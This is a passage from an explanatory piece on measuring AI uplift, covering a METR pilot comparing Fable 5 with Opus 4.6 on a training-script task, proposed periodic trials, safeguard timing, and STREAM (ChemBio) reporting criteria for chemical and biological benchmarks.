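Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody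 could hold back tasks they disliked.

This design measures how much a new model adds for someone who already has an older one, but not how much either adds for someone working without AI. A computer could also measure the task's result, so the gain may be larger than it would be for work that depends on judgement.

The pilot alone cannot separate execution from new knowledge, but researchers could run the four-group trials with its two models, using the older one in place of the condition without AI. If the newer model helped only people who already had the secret method, its advantage would be in execution. If it helped people without the method about as much or more, it might also be better at finding new methods.

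### Results that arrive after the next model

A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial like the one in Boston. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months. Companies would still run quicker benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. The Boston trial cost about as much as leading biology benchmarks, two of which METR estimates cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

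The proposal works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a danger, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model's weights. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to build. It warns against relying on trials alone, partly because people may later build tools that make a model more useful.

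A late result is still useful if readers can tell what the researchers tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For example, a company should name the exact model version, describe the active safeguards, and state which results would have changed its conclusion. It can give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, instead of publishing them.

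The criteria cover how fully a company reports a test, so a weak test can still get full marks. The guidance on uplift studies is preliminary. To separate execution from new knowledge, researchers would also have to report whether a solution had been published before the trial began, which documents each group received, and whether the solution could have been in the model's training data.
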